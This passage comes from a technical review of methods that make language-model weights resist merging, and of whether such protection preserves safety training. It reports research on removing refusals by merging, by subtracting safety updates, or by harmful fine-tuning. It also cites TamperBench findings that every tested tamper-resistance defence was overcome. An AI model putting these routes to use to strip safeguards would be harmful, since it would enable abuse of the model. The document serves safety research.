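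### Merges spoiled for other people

A protected update can also harm people who never wanted the protected skill. Suppose someone merges eight adapters whose licences all allow it, and one has undisclosed TRAP² protection. The merged model then also does worse on the other seven tasks, although the publishers of those adapters did nothing to prevent merging. Tang and colleagues account for this harm by defining a mergeable adapter as one that keeps its own skill after a merge and does not destabilise the other adapters.

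The person merging the adapters may not realise what went wrong. *Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that ordinary updates vary widely in how well they merge, partly because the base model already contains more knowledge of some subjects than others. A bad result therefore doesn't prove that an update is protected.

A better check is to run each update alone at half strength before merging. Jang and colleagues use this kind of re-scaling as a quick check before release, and users who download the weights can run it too. Most ordinary updates should still work, while a TRAP² update should collapse. Checkpoints protected with PaRaMS or MergeLock should also fail, because running a checkpoint at half strength means averaging its weights with the base model's.

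Finding the protected update doesn't make it usable in the merge. Tang and colleagues suggest giving a troublesome adapter less weight, pruning it, or keeping it separate and routing requests to it. With a TRAP² adapter, the first two changes may degrade its performance because of the protection, so routing is the remaining option.

Jang and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method to disrupt other people's merging pipelines. They recommend clear labels, such as a short README saying that the release is for standalone use and may not behave reliably in a merge. A label would do little to weaken the protection, since TRAP² doesn't depend on secrecy. But people who copy and re-upload models often lose or ignore labels, as the licence changes on Hugging Face suggest. A field in the adapter's settings file might work better, because merging software could check it automatically.

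A warning against merging also needs careful wording, because common LoRA software uses "merge" for folding a single adapter into its base. Users who only want to do that could be confused. A useful label would also list the strengths, number formats and base version the publisher has tested.

### Allowing some merges and blocking others

A company might want to let its partners merge a model but stop everyone else from doing so. Jang and colleagues leave this case outside the scope of TRAP². The simplest solution is to publish a protected update and give approved partners an unprotected one under contract, though any partner could leak it.

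TRAP² has no equivalent of the secret matrices that restore a MergeLock model. The publisher could give partners the difference between the ordinary and protected updates to add to the public release. But the difference between two rank-16 adapters can have a rank of up to 32, so it could be twice as large as the ordinary adapter. If it leaked, anyone could still recover the ordinary adapter by adding it to the public release.

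A publisher could instead try to build the permission into training, by adding the loss of an approved merge to the objective and still subtracting the loss at other scales:

L(1) + L(approved merge) − λ·E[w(s)·L(s)]

Nobody appears to have tested this. Even if it worked, it would not control who could make the merge. Anyone with the partner's update and the right scales could do it, so the publisher would have to keep either the update or the scales private.

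## Whether resistance to merging protects safety training

Jang and colleagues present TRAP² partly as a safety measure. They write that people can recombine released weights into mixtures that bypass safety alignment, the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, and they offer unmergeable weights as a remedy. Their argument depends on three assumptions, which are that merging weakens safety training, that a protected update spoils such merges, and that nobody has an easier way to get an unsafe model. The evidence for the first is mixed, and nobody appears to have tested the second directly. The third is wrong for anyone who can fine-tune a model.

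### When merging weakens refusals

The concern dates from 2024, when Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) describes merging the safety-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with another language model. The merged model tended to refuse harmful requests more often as the chat model's share increased.

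Other merges leave refusals intact. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested every pairwise merge of five task-specific models descended from an aligned base model. When the merged models were given harmful requests with no attempt to trick them, the rate of harmful answers stayed near zero.

The difference probably depends on whether the shared base has already had safety training. If it has, refusals are part of W₀, and averaging leaves them intact. If the base is a raw pretrained model, refusals are part of one publisher's update, and averaging weakens them.

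The size of the safety update matters too. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-following model. One copy learned to refuse adversarial prompts, which are harmful prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The other learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, from 0 to 3. They merged the two at equal weight, then trained the refusal model again on far fewer examples and repeated the merges. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts each model refused.

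| | Refusal model trained on 262,000 examples | Refusal model trained on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| Merged by TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

Gemma-3-1B-IT refused 28.7% of these prompts before either kind of training. After merging, the model therefore retained 88% to 95% of the refusals that the larger training set produced. With the smaller set, it retained 62% under plain averaging, 84% under TIES and only 1% under DARE combined with TIES.

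Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the length of the updates. With the larger training set, the refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update in every layer, so methods that favour large changes favoured refusal. But the model trained on fewer examples also refused less often on its own, which weakens the evidence for this explanation. The grading model is also a poor stand-in for an unsafe model, because it probably refused only 0.8% of the prompts as a result of having learned to reply with a grade.

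These results suggest that a publisher who mainly wants refusals to survive merging could instead use a large safety update, or one trained to tolerate merging as in SMAT. The merged model could then still work and still refuse. Merging a TRAP² update produces a broken model, which the person merging will presumably throw away before trying something else. However, strong refusal training can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. The model trained on 262,000 examples refused 26% of them, compared with 7% for Gemma-3-1B-IT.

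A user can also dilute safety training without an unsafe partner, by merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports tests of such merges on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper concludes that the public base model is a "safety floor", meaning that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model.

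That conclusion is too strong, because a raw base model may be willing to help with a harmful request but bad at following instructions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complies. Mistral-7B-Base scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version 0.64, most likely because the base model follows instructions poorly. A mixture that keeps the ability to follow instructions but loses the refusals could therefore be more dangerous than the base model.

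Merging can restore safety as well as weaken it. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. This merging scales down the fine-tuning update, so it would probably stop a TRAP² update from working.

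### What a spoiled merge would do with a harmful request

Jang et al., Chen et al. and Guo et al. measured how well merged models do tasks such as image classification, mathematics or programming. None of them counted refusals or harmful answers in their main experiments.

The tests reflect the methods' main purpose, which is to protect a publisher's work from free riders. Li and colleagues, for example, call the threat that MergeBarrier addresses "model merging stealing". Wang and colleagues do cite safety concerns as a reason for MergeLock, but they leave its use on large language models to future work.

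In one existing result, a Llama merge writes only hash signs, so it can't help anyone with a harmful request. The safety of a MergeGuard merge is less certain. The protected Gemma2 merge could still solve some programming problems, and nobody appears to have checked whether it also kept its refusals.

A proper test would measure refusals and ability together. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if a model complies with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Their main comparison allows a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some models scored high on harmfulness but had little ability left. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. By the same standard, a protection would succeed if every merge with an unsafe partner either refused harmful requests or lost most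 of its general ability.

The kind of failure also matters more for safety than for ownership. A publisher protecting a mathematics adapter is satisfied if the merged model does mathematics badly. But if the adapter was trained for safety, the merged model could fail by answering requests it should refuse. Poor performance on the publisher's own task is therefore not enough to show that a merge is harmless.

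In one situation, the protection has nothing to act on. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* points out that someone can subtract a safety update from a safety-tuned model to recover an unaligned one. If the person subtracts the whole update, the result is

(W₀ + ΔW) − ΔW = W₀

This is the public base model, which no protection on ΔW can affect. Subtracting half the update would leave s = 0.5, where a TRAP² update should fail.

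*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that weights that are safe on their own can become harmful once someone merges them.

### Fine-tuning as an easier route

Someone who wants a model without refusals can get one without merging, either by fine-tuning the released weights or by downloading a version that someone else has fine-tuned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

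TRAP² has no term in its objective to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from s = 1, where the protected model has to work, and nobody appears to have tested whether TRAP² makes harmful fine-tuning any harder. Rearranging the weights gives no obvious protection against it either.

Separate research tries to make safety training survive harmful fine-tuning, with little success so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most effective settings. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on at least one attack while keeping at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. Preliminary tests on larger models gave similar results, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct reaching 0.93.

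The hardened model that did best on worst-case harmfulness was trained with TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

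Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that were only 2% harmful. Once tuned, a defence called Booster lowered harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences in this comparison, at every setting tested.

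Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap between claims and outside tests. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Some models have resisted thousands of steps because their developers removed dangerous material from the pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

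Merging takes even less compute. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, a TIES merge took 95 seconds on a graphics card and less than 13 minutes on an ordinary processor. Unmergeable weights could therefore stop someone who can run a merge but cannot train a model. That person could still download an unsafe model made by someone else.

Protection against merging could matter more if defences against fine-tuning improved. Casper and colleagues list merging among the kinds of tampering that nobody has yet studied as attacks on tamper-resistant models. If a model could withstand long fine-tuning but lost its refusals in a simple merge, an attacker would choose the merge. A publisher would then need both kinds of protection, and would have to check that one doesn't undo the other, because TRAP² makes a model sensitive to changes in its weights, while defences against fine-tuning try to keep refusals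 stable under such changes.

### Mixing a safety-tuned model with an unsafe one

Someone who wants a safety-tuned model's abilities without its refusals might try merging it with an unsafe model. The safety-tuned model's publisher has to apply the protection against merging, because the unsafe model's publisher has no reason to.

If the protection works, the merge fails, but the user still has the unsafe model. The user misses out only on abilities that the safety-tuned model has and the unsafe one lacks. If the unsafe model could already help with the harmful task, the failed merge has prevented nothing. If it couldn't, the user can fine-tune the safety-tuned model instead.

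The protection may also miss unsafe updates that other people trained on the protected model itself. Adding one gives

W_safe + s·ΔW_unsafe

where W_safe is the complete protected model. Its own update stays at full strength for every choice of s, so TRAP² training doesn't directly cover this merge. MergeLock wouldn't prevent it either, since an adapter trained on the rearranged checkpoint already fits that checkpoint.

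Resistance to merging is more useful against accidental loss of safety training than against deliberate removal. A hobbyist might merge a careful medical model with a writing model without knowing that the writing model has lost its refusals. If the merged model produces nonsense, the hobbyist won't publish it. But the protected model would also spoil merges with safe models, and most of those merged models might have kept their refusals.

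### Mixing a dangerous specialist with a general assistant

The danger can also come from a skill that one of the merged models contributes. Suppose someone wants to merge a specialist model that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software with a general assistant that can plan and follow long instructions. The specialist's publisher has to protect its model against merging, because there may be no other public source of that skill. Protecting one assistant would achieve little, since the user could choose another.

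A failed merge is most likely to prevent harm in this case, because the user doesn't get a single model with both abilities and can't download an unsafe substitute. But the protected specialist still works alone, as its publisher intended, so the failed merge prevents harm only if the specialist can't do the damage by itself and the user can't add the missing ability by fine-tuning it, training a copy on its answers or running it alongside the assistant.

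Blocking the merge could even leave the specialist less safe. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) describes MergeAlign, which merges a specialist with a safety-tuned assistant to add the assistant's refusals. Medical and financial models merged this way scored about as well on safety tests as a strongly aligned model and kept their expertise. A hospital couldn't use this method to make a medical model safer if the publisher had made the model unmergeable.

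A more direct way for a publisher to keep a dangerous skill out of other people's models is to keep it out of the released weights. Casper and colleagues find that removing whole areas of science or engineering from the pretraining data can give more durable protection than safety training added later. They leave open whether this can work for skills with both harmful and beneficial uses, such as finding software flaws. Removing the data can't help when the dangerous skill is the reason for the release. The publisher's main safety decision is then whether to release the weights at all, because the specialist model has the skill before anyone merges it.
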